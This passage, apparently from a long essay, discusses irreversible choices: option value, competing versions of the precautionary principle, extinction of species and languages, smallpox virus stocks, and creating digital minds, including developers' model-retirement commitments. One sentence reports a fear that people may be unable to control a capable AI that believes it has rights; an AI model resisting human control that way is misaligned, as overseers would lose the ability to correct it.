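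Waiting is worthwhile only if later people also use what they learn. In the original example, p is really the chance that people learn the truth and then act on it. If they have an even chance of learning it but only a one in twenty chance of then acting on it, p is 2.5 per cent and waiting is the worse choice.

Waiting also lasts only if each generation chooses it again. Garfinkel and a co-author point out that if a movement has repeated chances to take a hard-to-reverse step, and the probability of taking it each time stays above some minimum greater than zero, it will almost certainly take the step eventually. At 2 per cent a year, the probability that it does so within fifty years is 64 per cent.

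### Survival as an option

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to human extinction in 2013. He argued that if people are deeply unsure about their ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer the future accordingly. The argument can appeal even to someone who suspects the future will contain more suffering than happiness, because humanity could continue for now and let better-informed descendants decide whether to go on. Those descendants could still choose to stop, but nobody could reverse extinction.

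*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that people in the worst futures are very unlikely to be able or willing to end things. If they could reflect carefully and coordinate on doing so, their world would probably not be so bad. The post quotes earlier versions of this objection. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI, who would make worse decisions than people would now. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if settlers spread through space before humanity has reflected together, distance could make it hard for them to coordinate on anything.

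In the example, suppose that survival leads to a future worth +100 with probability 0.6 and −120 with probability 0.4, leaving aside any loss from delay. Survival is then worth 12 without an option to stop. If c is the probability that people in the bad future would stop before it did any harm, the option adds 48c. It adds nothing in the good future, because people there would have no reason to stop. So if c is 5 per cent, the option is worth only 2.4, even if humanity would be quite likely to stop on average across all futures. There is no good way to estimate c, though the objection gives a reason to think it is small.

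Lukas Gloor, whom the post also quotes, accepts most of the objection but thinks some option value remains. Some risks of terrible outcomes would persist even after careful reflection, and descendants might discover arguments that change which risks look worst. If they came to an optimistic view after reflecting, the future might also be better by that view than it appears now. He concludes that option value can't make preventing extinction a top priority for someone who has little credence in optimistic views, but that it matters a good deal once that credence is reasonably large.

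Bostrom's argument covers improvement as well as stopping. People in a fairly good future could use better judgement to make it much better, and they are the most likely to be free to do so. The objection doesn't affect that benefit, though the benefit is little comfort to someone who worries mainly about the worst futures. One commenter on the post doubts that even the reflective futures would be good, because many people hold values the commenter finds horrifying, such as a taste for retribution. On this view, keeping humanity's options open is very different from keeping one's own open, since humanity may choose the opposite of what one would have.

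Another commenter complains that the post's title invites people to dismiss option value in general, when the objection concerns only extinction. The post recommends spending some effort now on improving the futures in which humanity survives, and doesn't recommend making extinction more likely.

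## The precautionary principle for irreversible harms

Calculating the value of waiting requires probabilities, which nobody has for many irreversible harms. Governments have mostly responded with the precautionary principle. They first wrote it into environmental agreements, in wordings that differ more than the single name suggests.

### The wording

The UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) contains the strictest version of the principle. Under paragraph 11, "activities which are likely to cause irreversible damage to nature shall be avoided", whatever their benefits. If an activity is likely to pose a significant risk, its proponents must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed".

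Ten years later, governments agreed on a much milder principle. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, from the same year, repeats most of that sentence in Article 3 but goes a little further. Parties to the convention "should take precautionary measures" against climate change, whereas the Rio Declaration only rules out one excuse for delay. The Rio wording also still allows a state to postpone a measure that is not cost-effective, while parties to the convention need only take into account that their policies should be cost-effective.

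Writers usually distinguish a weak version of the principle from a strong one. Under the weak version, which appears in the Rio Declaration, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Under the strong version, whoever proposes a risky activity must show that it is safe. The usual example is a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, Wisconsin, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists declared that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof.

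The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that this burden requires some threshold of evidence, not the certainty that critics take it to demand. The burden also gives developers a reason to investigate their own products. If the law treats a product as safe until somebody proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to know whether it is harmful. But the incentive helps little when the only way to find out is to take the risky action, as when a laboratory creates a digital mind to learn whether it suffers.

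The weak version has few opponents because it requires little. A government can comply with it by taking an uncertain threat seriously and considering the available measures, even if it finds them all too expensive.

### Why the strong version forbids everything

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the weak version and argues that the strong one gives no guidance at all. He takes the strong version to require regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost of regulating is high. The risk has to be scientifically plausible, but only minimally. His objection then needs two premises:

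1. The principle forbids any option that carries a plausible risk of serious harm.
2. In the cases that matter, every option carries such a risk, including doing nothing.

It follows that the principle forbids every option.

One of his examples is the American dispute over arsenic in drinking water, where the government had to decide whether to cut the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit was causing more than 100 deaths a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Spending that much may also cause deaths, because it makes people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. On a low-end estimate, one person dies for every $7 million that regulation costs, so the new limit might cause nearly 30 deaths a year. It might also make public water more expensive and lead people to switch to private wells,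 which contain more arsenic. The strong principle therefore forbids both limits, since either might cause deaths.

Sunstein finds the same pattern in slow drug approval and bans on nuclear power. Slow approval protects some patients from untested drugs but denies others a treatment, and a nuclear ban may lead a country to burn more coal.

Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* argues that many people still think the principle guides them because they see only some of the risks. They feel losses from the status quo more keenly than forgone gains, so they overlook the harm done by a ban. Many also assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human intervention. Farber's *Uncertainty* (2012) reports that the principle's supporters take the opposite view, that it corrects people's mistakes about probability.

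The version of the precautionary principle that Sunstein attacks is stronger than the one in the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted. He quotes the Charter's closing words about effects that are "not fully understood" but leaves out the start of the sentence, which limits it to activities likely to pose a significant risk. The Wingspread statement has no such limit, so his objection applies to it.

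### Sunstein's two replacements

Sunstein (2006) still thinks some harms call for special care, and in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* he proposes two narrower principles to replace the general precautionary principle.

Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an option, paying a premium now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. The principle applies the reasoning behind quasi-option value to regulation. For example, a forestry agency might halt logging for three years while biologists survey the trees, then let it resume if they find no risk of irreversible harm. The premium is the timber lost during the halt. The principle doesn't fix the size of the premium, and regulators who lack the probabilities can't calculate it.

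The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle covers outcomes that would be disastrous whether or not people could repair the damage. Under this principle, regulators should identify the worst case and take special precautions against it. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons for it. People sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss adds to the expected harm. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And officials sometimes know what might happen but not how probable it is, which economists call uncertainty.

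Sunstein still holds that every option carries risk, but he gives up the blanket prohibition. He attaches a warning to each of his two principles. The first is that irreversible harms are sometimes on all sides of a problem, and regulation can itself cause them. The second is that eliminating the worst case can cause more serious problems than it solves. With these warnings, the principles mainly identify the harms for which a regulator should accept a higher cost.

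### Comparing worst cases

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue a version of the precautionary principle that selects an option. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin can't forbid everything, because at least one option always has a worst outcome no worse than any other's.

As a general rule, maximin is far too timid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a choice between an option that pays 7 or 6 and one that pays 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible 15 to avoid a drop from 6 to 5. Gardiner therefore borrowed from the political philosopher John Rawls a set of conditions under which it makes sense:

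1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes, or only very insecurely.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Buying insurance fits this "core" principle well. Gardiner thinks climate change does too, and that people who argue over climate precautions are really arguing over whether the principle's conditions hold. He rejects Sunstein's premise that the principle rules out any option with a plausible risk. In his view, it rules out an option only if that option could have an unacceptable outcome and an acceptable alternative exists.

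*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, denies that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases. It instead points to several precautionary practices in navigation, which cannot all be placed on one scale from weak to strong. On the condition about unknown probabilities, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the better foundation for precaution is risk-avoidance, which means giving more weight to worse scenarios even when their probabilities are known. On that view, precaution doesn't require unknown probabilities, and it can give the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else.

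An alternative to maximin gives some weight to missed benefits. The decision theorist Sven Ove Hansson compares the two rules using the example of a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. People can add iron acetate, which does some harm to animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
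| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if iron is added. Minimax regret recommends adding iron. Regret is the difference between the outcome one gets and the best one could have got in the same circumstances, and it can reach 5 with iron and 7 without. Hansson regards maximin as the precautionary choice, because precaution is about avoiding the worst outcome. Others, who also want to be careful, prefer minimax regret because they think a missed chance to save the lake should count for something.

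### Peterson's charge of incoherence

In 2003 Martin Peterson proposed a precautionary rule that excludes any act with a non-zero probability of an outcome below a fixed floor. Three years later he argued that precautionary rules for fatal outcomes are incoherent.

He argues against the rule of preferring whichever act is less likely to be fatal when the fatal outcomes are equally bad. The rule conflicts with an important condition that he thinks any rational preference should meet. If someone's chances of ordinary good outcomes get worse, some reduction in the risk of a fatal outcome should exactly make up for it. Under the precautionary rule, the less deadly act is always preferable, so an exact balance is impossible and nobody can consistently accept both the rule and the condition.

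Peterson's argument would hold even if doing nothing were perfectly safe, so it doesn't depend on Sunstein's premise that every option is risky. Peterson disputes that avoiding disaster can take absolute priority over everything else, an assumption that some of the principle's defenders accept. The economist Jonathan Aldred, for example, interprets Gardiner's condition about gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them.

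Peterson seems to be right about ordinary risks of death. People accept some risk when they drive to concerts, and it would be strange to refuse on principle to trade any safety for any pleasure. It is less obvious that he is right about human extinction or suffering on a vast scale, because few people have settled habits of making such trades that could support his view.

### Steel's defence

In a 2014 book, the philosopher Daniel Steel defends a principle with three parts. The first repeats the weak version, that uncertainty must not be a reason for failing to act against serious threats. The second is a template, which says that if a threat meets some harm condition, and the evidence for it meets some knowledge condition, then people should take a certain precaution. The third, proportionality, limits how people fill in the template. The resulting rule must not also rule out the precaution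 it recommends, and people should choose the cheapest precaution that passes this test.

To apply the principle, regulators choose a safety target and then look for the least demanding standard of evidence that yields a consistent rule. In the arsenic case, bare plausibility fails as a standard because it would rule out both limits. If regulators instead required direct toxicological evidence, arsenic would probably meet the standard, but deaths from lost income would not, since researchers dispute both the effect and its mechanism. The rule could then recommend the lower limit without also ruling it out.

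Steel, like Gardiner, denies that the principle has to count every plausible risk. If it counts fewer, some options may carry no risk that counts. Steel's principle may also avoid Peterson's argument, because it gives rules for particular threats and need not rank every possible pair of acts.

Sunstein can fairly reply that a harm below the standard of evidence drops out of the decision, even if it is real and merely hard to study. Steel reduces this problem by insisting on the lowest standard that works, but he can't eliminate it.

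### A ban that might never end

These principles are easiest to apply when one option is a safe pause. Suppose a government must choose between permitting new kinds of minds and banning them, and neither choice can be undone. The ban could become permanent because the experts who know how to build such minds retire, the agency that enforces the ban wants to keep its work, and the beings who would gain most from repeal never exist to ask for it.

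Suppose permission is worth +200 if the minds live well and −120 if they suffer, the ban is worth 0 either way, and nobody knows the probabilities.

| Version | Answer | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak version | None | Uncertainty excuses neither choice |
| Strong version | Ban, or neither | Whether the ban itself needs proof of safety |
| Peterson's floor, set at −100 | Ban, or neither | Whether the ban could also end below the floor |
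| Gardiner's core principle | Ban, or none | Whether people care little about the lost +200 |
| Minimax regret | Permit | A possible regret of 120 against one of 200 |
| Steel's principle | Ban, permit or none | Which harm has the better evidence |
| Irreversible Harm Principle | The choice that keeps more options | How much each choice closes off |
| Catastrophic Harm Principle | Probably ban | Whether the ban could cause something worse |

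Maximin favours the ban only because the ban scores 0. If people count the good lives that never happen as a loss of 200, the ban's worst case is worse than permission's, and maximin favours permission. Philosophers sharply disagree about whether failing to create a happy being is a loss at all. A society can therefore get an answer from Gardiner's principle only if it has already settled part of the value question. If it considers a permanent loss of such lives unacceptable, the ban does not guarantee an acceptable outcome, so the conditions for using maximin are not met.

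Farber offers a rule that always gives an answer if people can put a value on the best and worst cases. Officials score each option by a weighted average of the two, with weight α on the worst case. Permission has a best case of 200 and a worst case of −120, so it scores 200(1 − α) − 120α, which is positive if α is below 0.625. Farber regards it as a virtue that officials choose between hope and fear directly, in terms they can understand, instead of having the choice hidden in technical analysis. However, the answer still depends on α, and no evidence determines what α should be.

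Steel's principle and the Irreversible Harm Principle both point instead toward a ban that lapses on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. It would cost less than an endless ban and keep more choices open. *Reconstructing Precaution, Deconstructing Misconceptions* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning, since its mild version of the precautionary principle favours making decisions in repeated rounds that produce information along the way.

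An expiring ban, however, does not guard equally against the two mistakes. Lawmakers can correct a needless ban at any renewal, but they cannot correct a wrong permission, and the ban, like any delay that people must keep renewing, is likely to lapse eventually. Requiring a vote to lift the ban would make a wrong permission less likely and a permanent ban more likely.

### Precaution in AI policy

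European Union law bases environmental policy on the precautionary principle. In July 2025 the principle also entered the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories recognise the principle's importance for systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the available data. Carter and Peterson had already found similar EU wording unhelpfully vague as a decision rule. The code's modest practical demand is that signatories should consider where current trends in the development and use of AI models are heading when they identify risks.

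A public statement released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, is closer to the strong version, though it doesn't name the principle. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed and, unlike the ban in the example, sets conditions for lifting the prohibition. Scientists would have to reach that consensus before anyone had built such a system, using theory and tests on weaker systems.

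## The extinction of species, languages and cultures

Extinction is still the standard example of an irreversible loss, and economists had it in mind when they worked out the value of waiting. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, grant that many other things are irreversible, but put the loss of a species in a separate class because people cannot reverse it and can do little to make up for it. This is close to what Sunstein calls a qualitatively distinctive loss.

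Most extinctions are a side effect of decisions about other things, such as where to plant crops. American law does, however, let a committee of senior officials approve a federal project that may wipe out a species.

### What is lost

The last passenger pigeon died in Cincinnati Zoo in 1914. Its death was no worse, as the loss of one bird, than the billions of pigeon deaths before it, but it mattered more because it ended the species. Someone who cares only about the welfare of individual animals may therefore see nothing special in extinction, while someone who cares about species will think it worse than any number of ordinary deaths.

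Fisher and Krutilla concentrate on what a species does for people. Its genes hold information, and breeders hoped, for example, to cross a perennial wild corn with the domestic crop. A species may also help to keep soil fertile or water clean. Farmers can use fertiliser in place of the organisms that fix nitrogen in soil, though this does some harm to the environment, but Fisher and Krutilla think that some ecosystem services have no substitute. They also count the pleasure of living among perhaps 15,000 species of butterfly, and acknowledge that some concern for species is religious or ethical and fits badly into their framework.

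A language also stores information, for instance in its names for plants, and some of this can survive in dictionaries and recordings. Relationships, such as those between teacher and learner, are harder to preserve. The regent honeyeater, a rare Australian songbird, has become so scarce that many young males grow up without older males to learn songs from. Ross Crates and colleagues reported in 2021 that about one male in eight sang only the songs of other species. The species had lost part of what its birds used to pass on to each other, even though its genes had survived.

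When a culture dies out, people can also lose a way of valuing things. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, which reflects how the local Māori regard it. They had pressed their claims to the river since the 1870s. If their culture had died out, probably nobody would have made the case for this to parliament, and other New Zealanders would not have known that they had missed an argument. A society that hopes to improve its values by reflection has particular reason to worry about such losses, because they remove people who might have pointed out its mistakes.

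### How much is disappearing

The best-known estimate is that a million animal and plant species are threatened with extinction. It comes from the 2019 global assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews the science of biodiversity. The Natural History Museum's *A million threatened species?*, by a scientist who worked on the estimate, explains the calculation. IPBES assumed that there are 8.1 million animal and plant species, including 5.5 million insects. Among the groups that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has assessed for its Red List, about 25 per cent of species are threatened on average. IPBES applied that rate to species other than insects and used 10 per cent for insects, which scientists know much less well. That makes 550,000 insects and about 650,000 other species, which IPBES reported as one million because the inputs are so imprecise.

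The total number of species is the least certain input to the IPBES estimate of how many are threatened. IPBES says that most of the more careful recent estimates of the total lie between 5 and 20 million, and that it chose one near the lower end to be conservative. If the threatened shares stayed the same, about 0.7 million species would be threatened out of 5 million, and about 3 million out of 20 million.

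A threatened species may still survive. Species in the mildest threatened category on the Red List, "vulnerable", have at least a 10 per cent chance of dying out within a century. Biologists have recorded fewer than 900 extinctions since 1500, but they look hard for very few species and have never described most of the rest. Among birds and mammals, which have the best records, about 1.5 per cent of species have gone extinct since 1500.

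Past extinction forecasts are a reason for caution. Fisher and Krutilla cite a 1983 estimate that as many as a million species could be gone by 2000, and call such numbers highly conjectural. Nobody has recorded losses near that scale. According to the Natural History Museum page, some early reports counted species with too little habitat left to survive in the long run, and journalists mistook these for species already gone. That explanation does not seem to apply to the 1983 estimate. The IPBES figure is easier to trust, partly because it builds on assessments of nearly 100,000 species and partly because it is a weaker claim.

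UNESCO's 2010 atlas listed about 2,500 languages as endangered or recently extinct, out of the 6,000 or more that people speak. Experts graded each language, mainly by whether children still learn it at home. Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021), in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, studied 6,511 spoken languages and classed 37 per cent as endangered, meaning that they are at least losing first-language speakers. Of these, 13 per cent have no first-language speakers left. The researchers call these languages "sleeping", the term many of the communities prefer.

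They then used the age structure of the population to estimate when each language that children are no longer reliably learning would lose its last first-language speakers. Without intervention, they expect the rate of loss to at least triple within 40 years, and at least 1,500 languages to have no first-language speakers by the end of the century. That is about 23 per cent of their sample, far below the 90 per cent in the most pessimistic earlier forecasts. The estimate could be too low, because it assumes that languages which children now learn normally will stay safe, or too high if communities respond, as speakers of Alutiiq in Alaska have done by starting a revival programme.

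A species or language can disappear years after the change that made its loss likely. The last speaker of a language may die sixty or seventy years after parents stop using it with their children. IPBES estimates that half a million land species still survive but will die out unless people restore their habitat. During those years, people can still prevent the loss. Conservationists prevented 16 bird extinctions between 1994 and 2004, while 10 other bird species died out or probably did.

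### Whether extinction is final

In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had produced three pups of the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. The company had read DNA from a fossil tooth and a skull, made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells, cloned the cells and implanted the embryos in dogs. The company says grey wolves and dire wolves share 99.5 per cent of their DNA, which leaves some 12 million differences in a genome of about 2.4 billion letters. Only 15 of the 20 edits copied dire wolf variants.

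The IUCN's specialists on the dog family concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor acceptable substitutes, since a substitute should be able to fill the extinct animal's place in an ecosystem. Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, first defended calling them dire wolves, arguing that biologists can classify animals by appearance. In May she told *New Scientist* that the pups were grey wolves with 20 edits, and that nobody could bring back an animal identical to an extinct species.

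Other researchers had come closer with the bucardo, a wild goat from the Pyrenees. The last one, a female, died in 2000, and in 2003 they cloned her from frozen cells. The kid died within minutes because its lungs were malformed. Even a healthy clone would have had no male to breed with. Many biologists think of a species as a line of descent, and on that view even an exact copy built from scratch would not belong to the species. The bucardo's case is less clear because the clone grew from a real bucardo's cell, so one could argue that the line had only paused.

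Some languages have come back more fully. By about the third century, Jews had largely stopped using Hebrew as an everyday language, but they went on praying, studying and writing in it. In the 1880s, settlers in Palestine began to raise children in Hebrew, and it is now the daily language of millions. The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann regards modern Hebrew as a hybrid, heavily shaped by Yiddish and the other languages its revivers grew up speaking.

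Wampanoag, an indigenous language of Massachusetts, had no speakers for more than a century, but written records of it survived. They included a Bible that the missionary John Eliot printed in 1663 and many deeds, wills and letters by Wampanoag people. In 1993 Jessie Little Doe Baird, a member of the Mashpee Wampanoag tribe, started a project to recover the language. She later studied linguistics at MIT and filled gaps in the vocabulary and pronunciation by comparing related languages. Her daughter became the first native speaker in generations.

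Suppose that a restoration were perfect. The philosopher Robert Elliot argued in "Faking Nature" (1982) that it would still lack something. He discussed a proposal to mine beach dunes for minerals, with a promise that the company would rebuild the dunes and replant them afterwards. Elliot's argument has three steps:

1. People value a wild place partly for its origin, because it came about without human design.
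2. A restorer can reproduce everything the place contains but not its origin.
3. The restored place is therefore worth less than the original, even if nobody can tell them apart.

He compared the rebuilt dunes to a perfect forgery of a painting. He also imagined owning a beautiful carving and then discovering that its maker had killed someone to get the bone it is made from. The carving looks the same, but the owner now has good reason to value it differently. A person who never learns the truth still loses something without knowing it.

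This shows that a thing's origin can affect its value, but not by how much. People can also find continuity in something other than the original materials, as they do in the craft and ritual of the Ise shrine. Elliot accepted that restoring a damaged place is better than leaving it damaged. He mainly objected to promising restoration in advance, because the promise makes destruction easier to approve. That worry now applies to de-extinction. When Colossal announced its pups, the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, suggested that de-extinction could become a foundation of species conservation.

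Restoration can return a type if enough information about it survives, for example in frozen cells or writing. It can return relationships only if the people or species that would take part in them still exist. Hebrew and Wampanoag both had a living people who wanted the language back, whereas much of the dire wolf's prey is also extinct. Restoration cannot supply an unbroken history or knowledge that nobody recorded. Records therefore matter a good deal, and Bromham and colleagues find that about a third of the 1,500 languages have little or no documentation.

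### The smallpox virus

People have also set out to cause an extinction. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026), and a vaccination campaign ended it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Laboratories kept frozen samples of variola, the virus that causes smallpox. In 1975, 75 laboratories had them, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*, but by 1984 only two did, one in the Soviet Union and one in the United States. Gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population, might one day drive some mosquito species extinct.

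A committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended in 1994 that both should destroy their stocks, according to *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory*. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states take decisions, agreed in 1996. It chose 30 June 1999 as the date, according to *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists*. The stocks were not destroyed by then, and in 2002 the Assembly's resolution *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised the virus's "further, temporary, retention". In 2011 the Assembly reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed but again set no date.

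The case for destroying the remaining stocks of smallpox virus is that the research is largely done and the virus could escape. Asher reports that a review for WHO in 2010 found no essential public health purpose for the stocks. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* adds two political arguments. Russia and the United States weaken their moral position against bioweapons by keeping the virus, and if they destroyed it, everyone would know that any new case was deliberate. The second argument looks weaker since 2014, when staff at an American facility came across decades-old vials, because an outbreak could also start by accident from forgotten samples. Six of the vials contained live virus, including one strain that nobody had seen before, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019).

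The forgotten vials also support the case for keeping the stocks, since doctors may need better drugs against an outbreak from an unknown source. In 2018 most of WHO's advisers thought that developers still needed live virus for antiviral drugs, but needed it for safer vaccines only in studies already approved. They were divided about diagnostic tests. WHO later noted rare cases of resistance to tecovirimat, the first drug approved for smallpox, in mpox patients who needed long treatment. Weinstein (2011) argues more broadly, in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, that variola alters the human immune response in ways scientists have only begun to understand, and that studying them might require the intact virus.

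Both sides of the debate over destroying stocks of the virus point out that someone might be able to recreate it from its published genome. This possibility makes destruction less final, because a government that regretted it might be able to get the virus back. It also makes destruction less useful, because terrorists might not need the stored samples. The size of each effect depends on how easy the virus is to recreate, and for whom.

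WHO forbids attempts to produce live variola from DNA, and no laboratory outside the two official ones may hold more than 20 per cent of the genome.

In 2024 the World Health Assembly endorsed keeping the smallpox virus for research, and it will review the matter by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. In the debate beforehand, recorded in WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting* (2024), the United States wanted to wait until the world was ready for an outbreak before destroying the stocks, and Russia wanted more research on antiviral drugs. Thailand still wanted the stocks destroyed, and asked countries that favoured keeping them to pay for low-cost vaccines for poorer countries.

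The United States then left WHO in January 2026. In March a group of senators asked in a letter whether the government would still accept WHO's inspections (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). The government admitted inspectors that spring, and WHO (2026) reports that they found nothing in Atlanta that needed immediate correction.

Each postponement has kept a choice open, as the theory of waiting recommends, but it has also prolonged the risk that the virus escapes. The delays have lasted 27 years partly because destroying the virus requires agreement on a date and the cooperation of the two governments that hold it, while keeping it requires neither.

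### Imposed and chosen loss

Hardly anyone would mourn the smallpox virus for its own sake. Cultures are different from the virus because their members have views about whether to keep them, though some members never got to choose. Bromham and colleagues mention massacres, punishments for speaking a language and the removal of children from their parents, none of which their statistics can fully capture.

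In other cases, a culture's own members led the change. In China around 1900, reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The custom largely disappeared within a few decades. An inventory of lost traditions would include foot-binding, although few people want it back.

Most language loss lies between these cases. Bromham and colleagues find that languages bordering many others tend to be less endangered, so people don't seem to give up a language merely because they meet another. Languages are more endangered where people spend more years in school and where there are more roads. These are correlations, and the schooling figures are national averages, but they fit a familiar story in which parents switch languages so that their children can pass exams and find work in town. Where schools teach only in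 the national language, parents make a real choice, but somebody else has decided the options. Bromham and colleagues cite evidence that bilingual teaching usually improves results without harming children's command of the national language, so the parents may not have needed to choose between the two. One test of whether people chose to lose a language is whether they would still give it up if they could keep it without losing income, schooling or safety.

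In 1992 the linguist Peter Ladefoged described a speaker of Dahalo, a dying language in Kenya, whose teenage sons spoke only Swahili. The man was proud that they had been to school. "Who am I to say that he was wrong?" Ladefoged asked. Nancy Dorian, a linguist who had worked with the last speakers of a Scottish Gaelic dialect, replied that the descendants of such families often regret the loss and blame their elders for it.

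Jürgen Habermas argued in 1994 that states should not protect cultures as conservationists protect species. He thought that a culture survives only by convincing its members, and that a state that guaranteed its survival would take away their freedom to reject it. Campaigns for a language can become coercive. In the 1920s a group called the Battalion for the Defence of the Language harassed people in Palestine for speaking Yiddish.

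Preserving a culture can wrong people, including children, if it makes them carry on a way of life for the sake of others. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, partly to protect the Amish way of life. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have asked the children, who might want to be pianists or astronauts.

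Dorian's point still has force, because the Dahalo father was also deciding for grandchildren who could not object. Recording the language would leave them some of the choice and require little of him, provided the community agrees and controls who may use the recordings. The Wampanoag of the eighteenth century wrote deeds and wills in their language only to settle their property, but those papers later let their descendants decide for themselves whether to revive it.

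## Creating digital minds

Creating a digital mind may produce a being that people can then wrong, whereas the extinction of a species is the loss of something that already existed. The usual advice to start small does little to protect the new being.

### Why small steps do not help

Even a single copy run as a laboratory test may be a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Drug trials also put their first human subjects at risk, but those people can consent beforehand and report afterwards how they feel. Nobody can ask a digital mind before it is created whether it wants to exist, and its later reports may be unreliable.

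In *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*, Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that language models' reports of their own feelings may be unreliable. Scientists can infer something about pain in other animals because animal brains share an evolutionary origin with human ones, but language models have no such shared origin. If they have feelings, those feelings may bear no relation to what the models write, so a model might suffer while producing cheerful text.

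The laboratory may therefore learn nothing from the trial. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) traces the uncertainty to disagreements about which signs of consciousness to test for and whether a computer could be conscious at all. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that tests alone can never settle the matter, because somebody must still judge whether the quality the tests measure amounts to consciousness. Simulating the trial to predict its result may not help either, since a detailed enough simulation might itself contain a mind.

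The laboratory cannot undo the first copy's suffering. It also cannot make up for that suffering by building a better version, because the improvement benefits a different being.

Copying can multiply a mistake made in creating a digital mind. Bradley and Saad (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that digital minds would take far more computing to develop than to run, so a developer who has paid for the development profits by selling many copies. People can stage the number of copies, for instance by running ten before a thousand, but only while a few developers control the weights, the numbers that define a trained model, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

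Claims are hard to withdraw once a society has recognised them. If a legislature protects certain systems from deletion and later doubts that they feel anything, it can repeal the law only by overruling people who still believe they do, and perhaps the systems themselves. Keeping a mistaken law could also be expensive. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes possible beings that might have stronger moral claims than humans to state aid and scarce resources. Mustafa Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, fears that people may be unable to control a very capable AI that believes it has rights. If so, people might be unable to withdraw its claims even if they wanted to.

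### What people can reverse

Developers can reverse some of the steps they take with a system.

| Step | Can people reverse it? |
| --- | --- |
| Pausing a running system | Yes, if they save its state |
| Retiring a model but keeping its weights | Yes, while somebody keeps the weights and can run them |
| Granting legal protection | In law yes, in practice perhaps not |
| Deleting the last copy of the weights | No |
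| Publishing the weights | No |
| Making a system suffer during training | No |

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) concern the second of these steps. The company promised to keep the weights of every model it releases or uses significantly internally for at least as long as the company exists, to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". It also interviews models about their retirement and records their preferences, though it did not promise to act on them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic responded to both requests.

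Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model, and the company gave it a newsletter after the model asked for somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic has not promised this for other models, because the cost grows with each model it keeps running.

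Keeping a model's weights is an inexpensive way to keep a choice open, but the promise to keep them does not cover experimental versions that developers discard before release or significant use. Saved weights preserve the model but not its individual conversations, so if the being that matters is one running copy with its own memories, the weights alone will not bring it back.

### What experts expect

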